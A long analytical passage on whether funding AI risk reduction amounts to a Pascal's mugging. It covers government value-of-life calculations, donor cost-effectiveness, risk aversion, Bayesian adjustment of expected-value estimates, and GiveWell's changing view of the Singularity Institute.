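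Any such discount is finite, so a mugger who can promise anything will eventually beat it. Planning gives better protection when nobody can raise the stakes in response to one's doubts. Arnauld imagines benevolent people of the future choosing between nets that prevent fevers and speculative machines that could help far more people. If they expect to overestimate the machines' chance of success, they should scale down their estimate before comparing the options. In the 1,000-dollar example, this adjustment would favour the health charity if such estimates were on average more than forty times too high. A vague sense that the estimate is unreliable would not be enough, since unreliable estimates can also be too low.

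### Refusing before doing the sum

No one has shown that a person is irrational if she refuses to pay but cannot say which rule she is following. Every complete and consistent rule considered here, including the one that requires her to pay, has some result that most people find repugnant. Philosophers who have spent years on the problem still disagree about which of these results is the least bad.

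Most people reject the mugger before they have estimated a probability, perhaps because he has no evidence, profits from being believed and can make up any number he likes. Their instinct to refuse is therefore no guide to how probable anything is. A person who calls AI risk work a Pascal's mugging is assuming that its chance of success is tiny, and she needs separate evidence for that. Yudkowsky could consistently refuse to pay the mugger and still worry about AI, because the baseline risk of 5 per cent that he gave Kruel is far higher than 1 in 10^16. That figure does not show how much a donation would achieve, however.

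## What a government or a donor buys at ordinary values

Unlike the mugger's offer, the case for government funding of AI risk work may not need astronomical stakes to make up for a tiny probability. American agencies routinely put a price on small reductions in people's risk of death, and they could use the same method for the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

### A government's sum

Suppose a programme lowers the chance that all 340 million Americans die by 0.01 percentage point, or one chance in 10,000. In expectation it saves 34,000 American lives. Agencies multiply such a number by the "value of a statistical life", which they mostly infer from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. At 12 million dollars per life, close to the figures that several agencies used for 2021, the programme is worth:

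340 million × 1/10,000 × 12 million dollars = 408 billion dollars

This calculation leaves out foreigners and future generations. A probability of one in 10,000 is not unusual here, since economists often ask people what they would pay to avoid a risk of about that size. But the calculation only gives the value of the reduction and doesn't show that anyone can buy it.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the method to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost less than 400 billion dollars over a decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage point. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Fewer than 9 billion people are alive, so each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe,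 and the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At 7 million dollars each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth 1.27 trillion dollars, or 646 billion after discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years.

Most of these inputs are cautious. At $11.8 million per life, a 3 per cent discount rate and the pair's best guess of a 0.5-point reduction, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. They also calculate that about 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. They prefer this argument to one that counts everyone who might ever live, because a government that followed the second argument would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and would lose their support.

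The result depends mainly on the assumption that the package lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. To make this plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This explains what the number means but provides little evidence for it. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, which they use, imply a risk of about 1.85 per cent over the decade, so a 0.1-point reduction would remove about an eighteenth of it. On the cautious inputs, the package fails the test if it lowers the risk by less than 0.062 points. If it achieves almost nothing, the government has wasted almost 400 billion dollars, however bad the catastrophe would be.

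AI accounts for very little of the package's cost. The itemised costs come to about 320 billion dollars, of which some 300 billion goes to preventing pandemics and up to 10 billion to AI safety and governance. The pair argue that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves even if they only prevented outbreaks as bad as Covid-19. A government could therefore buy the whole package while believing that the AI part does nothing. The AI part costs so little that it would also pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

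### How much of GDP?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones treats the effect of spending as a variable. In his model, a typical American divides her income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or turns out to be harmless. His baseline case assumes that the risk is 1 per cent if nobody spends anything, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that each year's worth of GDP spent halves the remaining removable risk. He values a life at 10 million dollars and gives future generations no weight. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

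The best share drops to 7.2 per cent if a year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk, and his formula puts it at zero if a year's GDP removes about 15 per cent. Since nobody knows the true values, he also ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from 0 to 2 per cent and the removable share from none to all of it. The average best share was 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1 per cent of the simulations, because the risk was very low or spending reduced it too little. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports his conclusion as spending at least 1 per cent of GDP, or more than 310 billion dollars a year.

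These shares seem much too high for the risks he assumes. GDP is about 85,000 dollars per person, so spending 15.8 per cent of it for ten years costs each American about 134,000 dollars. In return, their risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about 33,000 dollars at 10 million dollars per life. In the model, a decade of spending appears to cost only one year's consumption.

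Counting all ten years has the same effect as dividing the value of survival by ten. The best share is then zero for a 1 per cent risk, 8.3 per cent for a 5 per cent risk and 15.8 per cent for a 10 per cent risk. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. People who accept those estimates can still justify enormous sums, but people who put the risk at 1 per cent would also have to think the spending is considerably more effective than he assumed.

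In the model, the first billion dollars is also barely more effective than the hundredth billion. In the baseline case, 1 billion dollars lowers the risk by only about one in 8 million, compared with the one in 1,000 assumed for the same amount in the 1,000-dollar example. If few people work on a problem and cheap opportunities remain, a modest programme can be worthwhile even where the model's optimal spending is zero.

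Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get still larger figures because they don't model the effect of spending. They imagine a benevolent planner who faces a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone as soon as it takes over. They calculate that he would give up roughly 70 per cent or more of all consumption, every year for ever, to eliminate that chance. If safe AI would make the economy grow by 30 per cent a year and the planner discounts the future at 3 per cent, he would give up 87.5 per cent.

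Such growth makes the sacrifice less painful than it sounds. After giving up 87.5 per cent, people would return to today's level of consumption within about eight years. The planner also values being alive very highly. The published figures imply that he would consider life worth having until consumption fell to about a 47,000th of today's level. If that threshold were a fiftieth instead, the lowest figure, which assumes slow growth and an impatient planner, would fall from about 70 per cent to 39 per cent.

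The planner's offer is for complete and certain safety, which is not available to buy. By the same formula, with 30 per cent growth, he would give up about a fifth of consumption to lower the risk by one percentage point, about 0.2 per cent to lower it by 0.01 points, and nothing for research that made no difference. Growiec and Prettner call current underinvestment "colossal", and cite an estimate that the world spent about 50 million dollars on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020. Their model supports that conclusion only if more money would make AI safer.

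### The donor's higher bar

AI risk work can easily be worth funding for a government but not for a donor. If a government values an American life at 12 million dollars and counts only American lives, 10 billion dollars of the work pays for itself by lowering the chance of extinction by one in 408,000. A donor who can save a life abroad for 5,000 dollars could save 2 million lives with the same money. For the work to match that, even counting all 8 billion people, it must lower the chance of extinction by one in 4,000, a reduction about a hundred times as large.

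Shulman and Thornley's package costs about 80,000 dollars per life if it has a one in 1,000 chance of preventing 5 billion deaths. An American agency should consider that a bargain, but the donor should choose the health charity unless she also counts future generations. She would be refusing because of the price, so she would need no special objection to small probabilities.

### A high risk and a small difference

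Funding AI risk work could be a Pascal's mugging even if the risk is high, because the funding may still have only a tiny chance of making a difference. People often overlook this when they reply that the risk is too high for the work to be a mugging. Suppose astronomers give an asteroid an even chance of hitting the Earth, and a stranger in an alley offers to deflect it in exchange for a wallet. The offer is as poor as the one Bostrom's mugger made, because handing over the wallet is very unlikely to change whether the asteroid hits.

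The reply also depends on the premise that, if the risk is high, whoever is deciding can do a lot to lower it. This is plausible for the American government, which can regulate the companies that build AI systems, but doubtful for someone with 1,000 dollars to give. Advocates who make the reply often have governments in mind. They argue that society should act, and they assume that it could make a real difference. That assumption is harder to justify when the reply is made to a person deciding whether to donate or change careers.

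Bram Cohen, who created BitTorrent, had this dispute with a reader of his blog. He had compared funding AI safety groups to giving money to someone who claims to be in touch with aliens. The reader objected that surveys put the chance of extinction from AI at 5 per cent or more. Cohen replied that the chance he had called tiny was that of certain researchers saving everyone, and he thought the money should go to people working on actual AI. The reader accepted the logic but proposed a coordinated halt to building more powerful AI instead. He said that any particular group might have less than a 1 per cent chance of success, but a halt had at least a 5 per cent chance of working.

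Neither man gave much evidence for his number. But if the reader is right, the objection applies to a particular group's plan and not to AI risk work in general. Lobbying for a halt also needs donors, and each would again have only a small share in whatever the campaign achieved.

### Votes, engines and asteroids

Most people accept a tiny chance of making a difference in other joint efforts. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives examples of people who think it prudent to act on chances of around one in a million. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one in a million flights end in a fatal crash because of an engine failure. Pilots still rehearse for engine failures in simulators, although a pilot who skipped the training would probably never cause a death. Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to destroy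 civilisation, though the chance that one hits Earth in a given century is at most one in a million.

Voting is the closest parallel to donating. In an election with 10 million voters, one vote has between a one in 10 million and a one in a million chance of deciding the result. If a win for the better party would be worth 500 dollars to each of 10 million people, the vote has an expected value of at least 500 dollars to them in total. With ten times as many people, the chance is ten times smaller and the total benefit ten times larger, so the vote is worth the same.

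At 12 million dollars per life, the 1,000-dollar donation is likewise worth only about a cent to any one American, but about 4 million dollars to all 340 million. The donor has a small chance of making a difference because her gift is a small part of a large effort, whereas the mugger is almost certainly lying, and even a million victims handing over their wallets would not fund a programme that works.

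By itself, one in a billion is well below the post's threshold of one in a million, and at the assumed rate a donor would have to give a million dollars to reach it. The post avoids this problem by applying the threshold to any reasonable way of dividing the work, so the donor may consider the whole programme's chance of one in 1,000. The post also allows that people may be too cautious about flying or may vote too often. If so, it is because the expected benefits don't justify the effort, and not because small probabilities rule it out in advance.

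A commenter under the post pointed out an important difference between elections and AI: well-understood models support the estimate for a vote, however small it is, whereas a Pascalian probability is more or less made up and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Another commenter described estimating what a year of AI safety work would achieve by multiplying five uncertain numbers. If each could be ten times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 100,000 in either direction. The post's author agreed that this uncertainty matters but wanted people to lower their estimates to account for it and then act on them.

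A voter also knows which candidate her vote helps. A third commenter proposed ignoring any argument that supports the opposite action equally well. The commenter's example was AI research done centuries too early, which might speed up the technology or lock in mistakes. A donor who can't tell whether her money would help or harm should refuse, however likely it is to change the outcome.

### Baez and the bet that cannot be repeated

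John Baez objected to relying on averages for a large bet that he could make only once. *John Baez on Charity* reproduces his answer to someone who asked what he would do with $100,000 he had to give away. He said he would probably choose Médecins Sans Frontières, because he was risk-averse and the organisation seemed to accomplish what it set out to do.

He is right that repetition matters. Suppose a donor can either save one life for certain or take a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000. If she takes the gamble once, she will probably save nobody. If she takes 500 independent gambles, she has a 99.3 per cent chance of saving more lives than if she had played safe every time. A donor who faces the choice only once can't use that near-certainty to justify gambling.

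She can still have a good reason to gamble. *On expected utility, part 2* argues that a bet that will probably fail may be worth making if success would matter enough. A commenter under *John Baez interviews with Eliezer parts 2 and 3* went further and said that anyone who chooses consistently is maximising the expected value of something, though it may grow more slowly than the number of lives saved. He thought that anyone who doesn't do this must have circular preferences, and that one big bet is no different from many small ones.

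Other donors can supply the repetition that one person lacks, as Wilkinson replied to Monton. If 10,000 people each take the 1 per cent gamble independently, about 100 succeed, and together they save about 100,000 lives, compared with 10,000 if they had all played safe. This pooling works for medical research projects that succeed or fail independently.

Pooling works less well for extinction. A million people who give 1,000 dollars each raise the billion dollars in the example, but their donations all go toward preventing the same event, and together they still have only a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing it. With the same money, the health charity would almost certainly save 200,000 people, at 5,000 dollars per life. Pooling therefore removes the objection that one donor's share is too small, but Baez's objection to long shots still applies to the group. Donors could reduce the risk of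 achieving nothing by also funding work on pandemics and other dangers.

### Cautious about what?

In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, it can be rational to avoid risk as Baez does. To value a gamble, a person starts from its worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. Someone who goes by expected value uses the chance itself as the weight, while a cautious person uses a smaller weight, such as the square of the chance. A 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives is then worth 0.01² × 1,000 = 0.1 lives to the cautious person, so she would rather save one life for certain. The rule gives every gamble a single number, so her preferences aren't circular, and the forum commenter was wrong to think that only expected value avoids circular preferences.

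Caution can also favour AI risk work, depending on what the donor is cautious about. If she squares the probability that her own 1,000 dollars make the difference, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 8 billion lives is worth eight billionths of a life to her, and she should prefer almost anything else. But she could instead square the probability that humanity survives. Suppose the programme lowers the risk from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent. The chance of survival rises from 0.9 to 0.901, and its square rises by 0.0018. Someone who goes by expected value would count the improvement as 0.001, so the cautious donor gives it 1.8 times as much weight, and her share of the programme is worth about 14 lives instead of 8.

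Insurance has the same logic. A cautious person insures her house because she is worried about losing it, even though she will probably get nothing back for her premium. But the result depends on the numbers, because a donor who uses squared weights and thinks extinction more likely than not gives the improvement less weight than she would under expected value. Caution could also count against the programme if she fears that humanity might survive into a future worse than extinction.

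The philosophers Hilary Greaves, Teruji Thomas, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that wanting to make a difference oneself can leave everyone worse off. Suppose a million people are in danger and nobody knows which of them the 10,000 donors will save. If every donor plays safe to be confident of having saved someone, each person in danger has a 1 per cent chance of rescue. If every donor gambles, that chance is about 10 per cent, and the group will almost certainly save far more people. Everyone in danger would want the donors to gamble, because playing safe serves only each donor's wish to have saved someone personally.

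With extinction, the group can't be nearly certain of doing better, but people's prospects can still suffer. The billion-dollar programme lowers everyone's chance of dying by one in 1,000. If the health charity's 200,000 beneficiaries were a random selection of humanity, each person would have a one-in-40,000 chance of being saved by its work. But they are mostly poor people who face much greater dangers than the average donor, so someone who wants to help the worst off first has a reason to choose the charity whatever their attitude to risk.

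### Who can object

The objection from tiny probabilities fails for a government deciding on a whole programme. One in 1,000, or even one in 10,000, is well within the range of risks that its agencies already pay to reduce. A legislator who opposes the funding should argue that the programme would not lower the risk enough or that the same budget would save more lives elsewhere. Much the same is true for a large foundation, because at the rate assumed in the 1,000-dollar example, a 100-million-dollar grant has a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing extinction.

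The objection does hold for a small donor who wants to be reasonably sure that her own gift will help someone. She can consistently give to Médecins Sans Frontières, and her preference may be good for her, since people who see results probably keep giving. But she can't defend it purely as concern for the people in danger, because they lose nothing if the credit for saving them is shared among a million donors. If they are all she cares about, she should ask what the whole programme achieves for its cost. She can't learn that from any of these calculations, because every one that links money to safety starts by assuming the effect.

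## GiveWell's refusal to recommend the Singularity Institute

GiveWell recommends charities based on evidence that their programmes work. Around 2010, some of its readers wanted to know whether to give to the Singularity Institute. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, spent about two years on the question and decided against recommending it. Because he explained his reasons at length, this is the clearest case of someone declining to fund AI risk work for lack of evidence that it would succeed. By 2016 he had changed his mind and was arguing for grants to the field.

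In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but that he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. He added in the comments that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figure. The donor in the 1,000-dollar example has the same one-in-a-billion chance of success, so a small chance alone did not put him off. But he could find no basis for any figure, and could not comfortably say that the institute's chance of success was above any threshold, however low.

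The philosopher Nick Beckstead replied that people can refuse to name a probability and still be confident that it exceeds some minimum. He had no idea how likely the copper market was to do really well in 30 years, but he would put the chance at one in 1,000 or more. He thought the same was true of many existential risks. This is a fair answer to someone who doubts the baseline risk, but Karnofsky mostly doubted the chance of making a difference to it, and a minimum for the risk does not establish a minimum for that chance.

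### The 2011 interview

Karnofsky (2011) published his notes from an interview with Jasen Murray and others from the institute. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality, other staff were trying to publish academic papers, and visiting fellows were working on the theory of friendly AI. The institute hoped to build such an AI itself one day, which could cost several million dollars a year.

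Karnofsky asked whether more money would let the institute do more. Its representatives said they had no immediate plans for extra funds, although they liked to keep a small surplus for opportunities. A new donor's $1,000 might therefore have sat unspent, and its chance of preventing a catastrophe would have been close to zero even if the catastrophe was almost certain. So Karnofsky concentrated on what to tell people who were already giving. The institute later told him that it could use more money.

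He told the institute that he accepted many of its most controversial views, including that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity. He suspected that the institute's work wouldn't help, but he knew little about AI research and gave that intuition little weight. He looked for signs that an outsider could check. One was explicit support from people who ought to understand the subject. Another was an achievement that many had attempted and few had managed, such as a patent or a commercially successful invention. The mission didn't require such an achievement, but he thought that a team with rare insight should be able to produce one along the way, perhaps in speech recognition or translation.

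The institute's representatives agreed that they needed to prove themselves. They were less sure about doing so through inventions, because publishing general knowledge about how to build AI might help someone else build a dangerous one first. They named as supporters the investor Peter Thiel, who had given 250,000 dollars in the past year, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had spent several days looking around the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and had found none.

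Karnofsky said some people had told him that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation, an argument he called a Pascal's mugging. The institute's representatives agreed with him, saying, "Others may invoke Pascal's Mugging on our behalf but we don't." Both sides therefore thought the institute had to show that its chances were reasonable, but they disagreed over whether it had.

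Karnofsky later put his doubts to Tallinn. They discussed "tripwires", automatic mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it behaved in ways its makers did not expect (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011). Tallinn admitted that such tools were hard to value when nobody knew how soon they would be needed. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

### The Bayesian adjustment

In August 2011 Karnofsky turned his discomfort into a general argument. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) criticises donors who multiply a few guesses together and give to whichever charity scores highest. It borrows a remedy from the beer-review site BeerAdvocate, which ranks each beer as though it already had ten reviews at the overall average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with 100 scores 4.88.

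Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so GiveWell asked Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, to work out a version that uses the size of the likely error instead. Measure the value of an action in units such that the average action is worth 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Suppose that these values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that someone estimates the value of a particular action at X, with a normal error whose standard deviation is s. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the true value is v is proportional to

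exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(X − v)²/2s²)

The first factor is small if v would be an extraordinary value for any action. The second is small if v would mean that the estimate was badly wrong. Their product is largest where v² + (X − v)²/s² is smallest, and setting the derivative to zero gives v = (X − v)/s², or

v = X/(1 + s²)

The product is also a bell curve, so this peak is its mean, which is the adjusted expected value. An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 becomes 10/2 = 5. The same estimate with an error of 10 becomes 10/101, or about 0.1.

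Karnofsky then applied the formula to the mugger's claim. It has so little evidence behind it that the true value could easily be zero or twice the stated value, X, so Karnofsky set the error equal to X. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so the offer becomes less attractive each time the mugger raises it. People who instead try to be cautious by assuming a 99.99 per cent chance that the claim is worthless still value it at X/10,000, which grows without limit as the promise grows.

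The formula also shows how better evidence changes the adjusted value. Suppose 100 researchers each estimate a value of 10 with an error of 10. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates has an error of 1, and the adjusted value rises from 0.1 to 5. If they all relied on the same guess, the adjusted value stays at 0.1. Karnofsky therefore gave more weight to conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of analysis, and the more someone asked of him, the more evidence he wanted.

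Karnofsky acknowledged that he trusted his intuitions more than the formula, and that he would probably still object even if the mathematics was flawed. The formula may therefore justify his refusal without having caused it. It is also compatible with expected value as a goal. Toby Ord, who was advising donors at Giving What We Can, pointed out in the comments that Karnofsky was criticising unadjusted estimates. Someone who scores 150 on one IQ test should expect a lower score on the next, and Ord thought donors should likewise expect impressive charities to be less effective than they first appear.

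### The best-looking of many guesses

A further problem is that the highest estimate tends to be too high, even if the estimates are right on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler described this formally in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse. Suppose a donor compares 100 programmes that would each save 10 lives with her money. She doesn't know this, and her estimates have a standard error of 4 lives. The highest of the 100 estimates will typically be about 20, because its error happens to be large and positive. She picks that programme, expects to save 20 lives and saves 10. If she had compared only ten programmes, the highest estimate would typically have been about 16, so comparing more programmes leads to greater disappointment.

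Smith and Winkler propose making a Bayesian adjustment to every estimate before choosing. If all the estimates are equally rough and the donor has the same prior for every programme, this lowers the figures without changing their order. It can change the order when some estimates are rougher than others. A donor who searches every cause she can think of for the one with the most at stake is likely to choose one whose estimate is very rough, and AI risk work is an obvious candidate.

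In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, a former GiveWell analyst accepts that the optimizer's curse is a problem but doubts the Bayesian remedy. The remedy works well for an organisation with records of many past estimates and how each project turned out. Donors to speculative causes have no such records, so they have to invent the prior. To show how arbitrary this can be, the analyst estimates the chance that someone develops whole-brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain on a computer, within the analyst's lifetime. The first guess was 1 in 10,000, which became 1 in 100 on reflection and then 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. On this view, Karnofsky's gut adjustments are ordinary critical thinking, and calling them Bayesian makes them sound more exact than they are.

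Even the figures for well-studied health programmes can be unreliable. In a follow-up post, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, GiveWell reports that it found serious flaws in a well-known set of cost-effectiveness estimates for aid programmes.

### How the answer depends on the prior

Karnofsky's result that larger claims count for less depends on his assumption that the error grows with the claim. If the error stays at 10, larger claims count for more.

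| Claimed value | Adjusted value if the error equals the claim | Adjusted value if the error is always 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 9,901 |

Assuming that an estimate's error is as large as the estimate itself is reasonable in Pascal's mugging, where the mugger can name any number he likes. It is less clearly right for AI risk, where the large number comes from the world's population and was not made up to impress donors.

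The bell curve's thin tails also matter, because they give an action ten standard deviations above average a prior probability of about 1 in 10^23. Anyone who starts from that prior has nearly ruled out exceptional opportunities before hearing about one. If instead one action in 1,000 comes from a much more varied group, with a standard deviation of 10, an estimate of 10 with an error of 1 is adjusted to 9.9, compared with 5 under the original prior. With an error of 10, the adjusted value is still about 0.1. A fatter tail therefore does very little for a charity whose estimate is a rough guess, although it helps one with good evidence.

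Ord wrote that neither a normal nor a log-normal prior was correct for the mugger. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, so some actions are worth ten or a hundred times as much as others. Suppose the prior has a spread of one power of ten around a typical action, and a charity claims to do a million times as much good as that, with an error of two powers of ten. The same formula applies to the exponents, so the claimed exponent of 6 becomes 6/(1 + 2²) = 1.2, and the adjusted median is 10^1.2, or about 16 times the typical action. A trillionfold claim with the same error has an exponent of 12 and an adjusted median of about 250 times the typical action, so the estimate still rises with the size of the claim, even though the discount is heavy.

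The discount can still decide which donation is better. In the 1,000-dollar example, the AI donation appears to do forty times as much good as the health charity. If the health charity does exactly 100 times as much good as a typical charity, the AI donation appears to do 4,000 times as much. With the same prior and an error of two powers of ten, the AI donation's adjusted median is about 5 times the typical charity and its mean about 44 times. Both are below 100, so the health charity is the better choice, and the donor can reach that conclusion without ignoring small probabilities or appealing to Pascal's mugging.

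People who disagree about charities may therefore be disagreeing about how much charities vary. David Barry, another commenter, worked through an example using an estimate that a certain type of health programme saves a life for 100 dollars. He assumed that this figure came from the best 5 per cent of such charities. A donor should then expect a typical one to save a life for about 4,500 dollars if the middle 95 per cent vary by a factor of 10,000, or about 260 dollars if they vary only tenfold. He thought GiveWell was closer to the first assumption and Giving What We Can to the second.

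In 2013, a critic on LessWrong objected that Karnofsky's kind of prior gives some events extremely low probabilities, and that nobody has good enough reasons to be so confident. Karnofsky replied that his prior was about how much better one action can be than another, not directly about the number of lives at stake. Suppose one action has a 1-in-10^10 chance of saving 10^30 lives and another has an even chance of saving one. The first looks 2 × 10^20 times better. But the person saved may help others, who help others in turn, and this could slightly raise the chance of an enormous benefit later. The real gap may then be much smaller than the calculated one.

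He also defended assigning very low probabilities. If someone promises to pick a whole number at random between 1 and 10^100, most numbers in that range must have a probability of about 1 in 10^100 or less. A listener who then hears which number came up will quickly believe it, so evidence can overcome a tiny prior. He agreed with his critic that the adjustment doesn't rule out every charity working on existential risk, but he thought it did rule out those whose only appeal is that the stakes are huge.

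Yudkowsky joined the discussion to reject that appeal too, and asked who supposedly accepted Pascal's mugging. He said he would not take on a long-term project with a chance of success as low as 1 in 2,000. He applied this threshold to the whole effort because each extra dollar in a large effort is bound to have a minute effect. A speaker had once multiplied an 80 per cent chance that AI arrives, an 80 per cent chance that it kills everyone without safeguards, a 40 per cent chance that people manage the safeguards and a 30 per cent chance that current work is the reason. She got about 7 per cent, which Yudkowsky thought was as good a reason to act as people have for founding an internet start-up.

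Another commenter disputed the 30 per cent figure, arguing that it has to be the chance that humanity survives if donors fund the institute and dies if they don't, and that this chance should be very low for a group without impressive achievements elsewhere. If that factor is below about 0.2 per cent, the product falls below Yudkowsky's own limit of 1 in 2,000. The two sides agreed on the principle, so Karnofsky's original question about the quality of the team remained.

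### The 2012 assessment

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky made three objections to the institute's plan. For the first, he imagined that the institute had built an AI far more intelligent than people and believed its goals were safe, and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent because, by the institute's own reasoning, a small mistake in the goals or in the AI's picture of the world could be fatal, and nobody could run an experiment first.

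His next objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool". Google Maps is a tool because it compares routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car. Karnofsky called software that carries out its own plans an "agent". He expected that people could build very advanced AI as a tool and use it to study how to make agents safe. The institute seemed to assume that advanced AI would have to be an agent. Finally, he thought AI would develop in ways nobody had foreseen, and he gave a probability of over 90 per cent that the institute's distinction between "friendly" and "unfriendly" goals would end up irrelevant.

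He concluded that the work would most likely have no effect, and that if it did affect the risk of extinction, it would increase that risk. This goes further than asking for evidence, because a donor who believes it should refuse even if her money is certain to affect the risk.

The assessment also covers the institute as an organisation. Karnofsky could find no clear published answer to his objections and few impressive endorsements. Someone stole $118,803 from the institute in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund for future grants. He argued that withholding money from the institute would serve its mission by giving it a reason to improve.

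Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director a few months earlier, accepted much of this. He said Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct or wrong for reasons the institute had never clearly explained. He listed recent improvements, such as a strategic plan, a working donor database and several people checking the bank accounts. He wrote that when he started as an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate. When a commenter said the improvements had needed more money, Muehlhauser replied that many had cost very little and came from a beginner's guide to running non-profits. Karnofsky's outside checks had evidently found real problems in how the institute was run, though bad bookkeeping is weak evidence that its theories were wrong.

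### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

*Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell, recounts what happened next. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky had assumed that every important subject has its experts, and that if AI experts did not endorse the institute, they probably had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. His best guess was that these arguments concerned the difference between tools and agents.

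After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues mostly seemed uninterested in the danger or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. Then Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, whose message Karnofsky thought was very similar to the institute's. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book, but it received a lot of praise. The computer scientist Stuart Russell agreed that giving AI the right goals was a real problem, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak. None of the researchers used his distinction between tools and agents. A conference in early 2015 confirmed his impression that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

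A small calculation shows why this mattered. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a group's ideas are sound. If experts would endorse sound ideas 60 per cent of the time and unsound ones 20 per cent of the time, their silence lowers that probability to a third. If the experts are barely paying attention and would endorse sound ideas 10 per cent of the time and unsound ones 5 per cent, their silence lowers it only to about 49 per cent. Karnofsky had taken the silence to mean that experts rejected the case, but he later came to believe that they had never considered it.

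Advances in machine learning had also made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that people would struggle to see how an AI reached its conclusions. The institute, by then called MIRI, had also improved its operations. *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), a shorter version of the account, explains that he had become less insistent on feedback loops, meaning chances to try something, see the result and adjust. He had studied the history of philanthropy and found many cases in which people achieved a great deal mainly by reasoning about the future. In terms of the Bayesian adjustment, he now had a wider prior for speculative projects. He was not certain he had been right to abandon his earlier views, and he still sympathised with people who held them.

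Nearly all of these reasons concern the danger, the critics or speculative projects in general. He cited no result showing that spending on AI risk work had made a catastrophe less likely. Someone who refused to fund the work in 2012 for lack of such a result could therefore have refused for the same reason in 2016.

The rules of Karnofsky's employers changed along with his views. GiveWell's requirement that programmes be "proven" left it with few new charities to recommend, and in the summer of 2012 it prepared a paper for its board on whether to relax the requirement. Open Philanthropy helped fund a round of AI safety grants in 2015, and Karnofsky argued the following year that the field was an outstanding opportunity for philanthropists. Open Philanthropy (2017) reported that donors gave over 100 million dollars on its recommendation in 2016, across all its causes and excluding GiveWell's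 top charities. It later gave 30 million dollars to the AI company OpenAI, about sixty times the Singularity Institute's annual spending at the time of the interview. Karnofsky left in April 2024, and the organisation now calls itself Coefficient Giving.

### Evidence about an event that has never happened

A malaria charity can compare villages that received nets with villages that did not, but nobody can make such a comparison for human extinction. Donors would see no catastrophe whether an AI risk group had prevented one or had achieved nothing in a world that was never in danger, so it is unfair to demand a record of prevented catastrophes.

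A donor can also fairly ask what the group would do with more money, whether its accounts are in order, and whether it has replied seriously to the best-known objections. She can ask whether the argument for funding it depends on facts about the world, the proposal or the staff, because an argument that would support any charity with the same goal gives her no reason to choose this one. Karnofsky suggested this test in 2010, when he complained that most arguments for funding existential risk charities would sound equally good whatever those facts were.

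Endorsements and prizes are easy to check, but Karnofsky's experience shows that their absence can be misleading in a young field. Asking for commercial inventions favours groups that are good at building AI, a skill the institute feared would make the danger worse.

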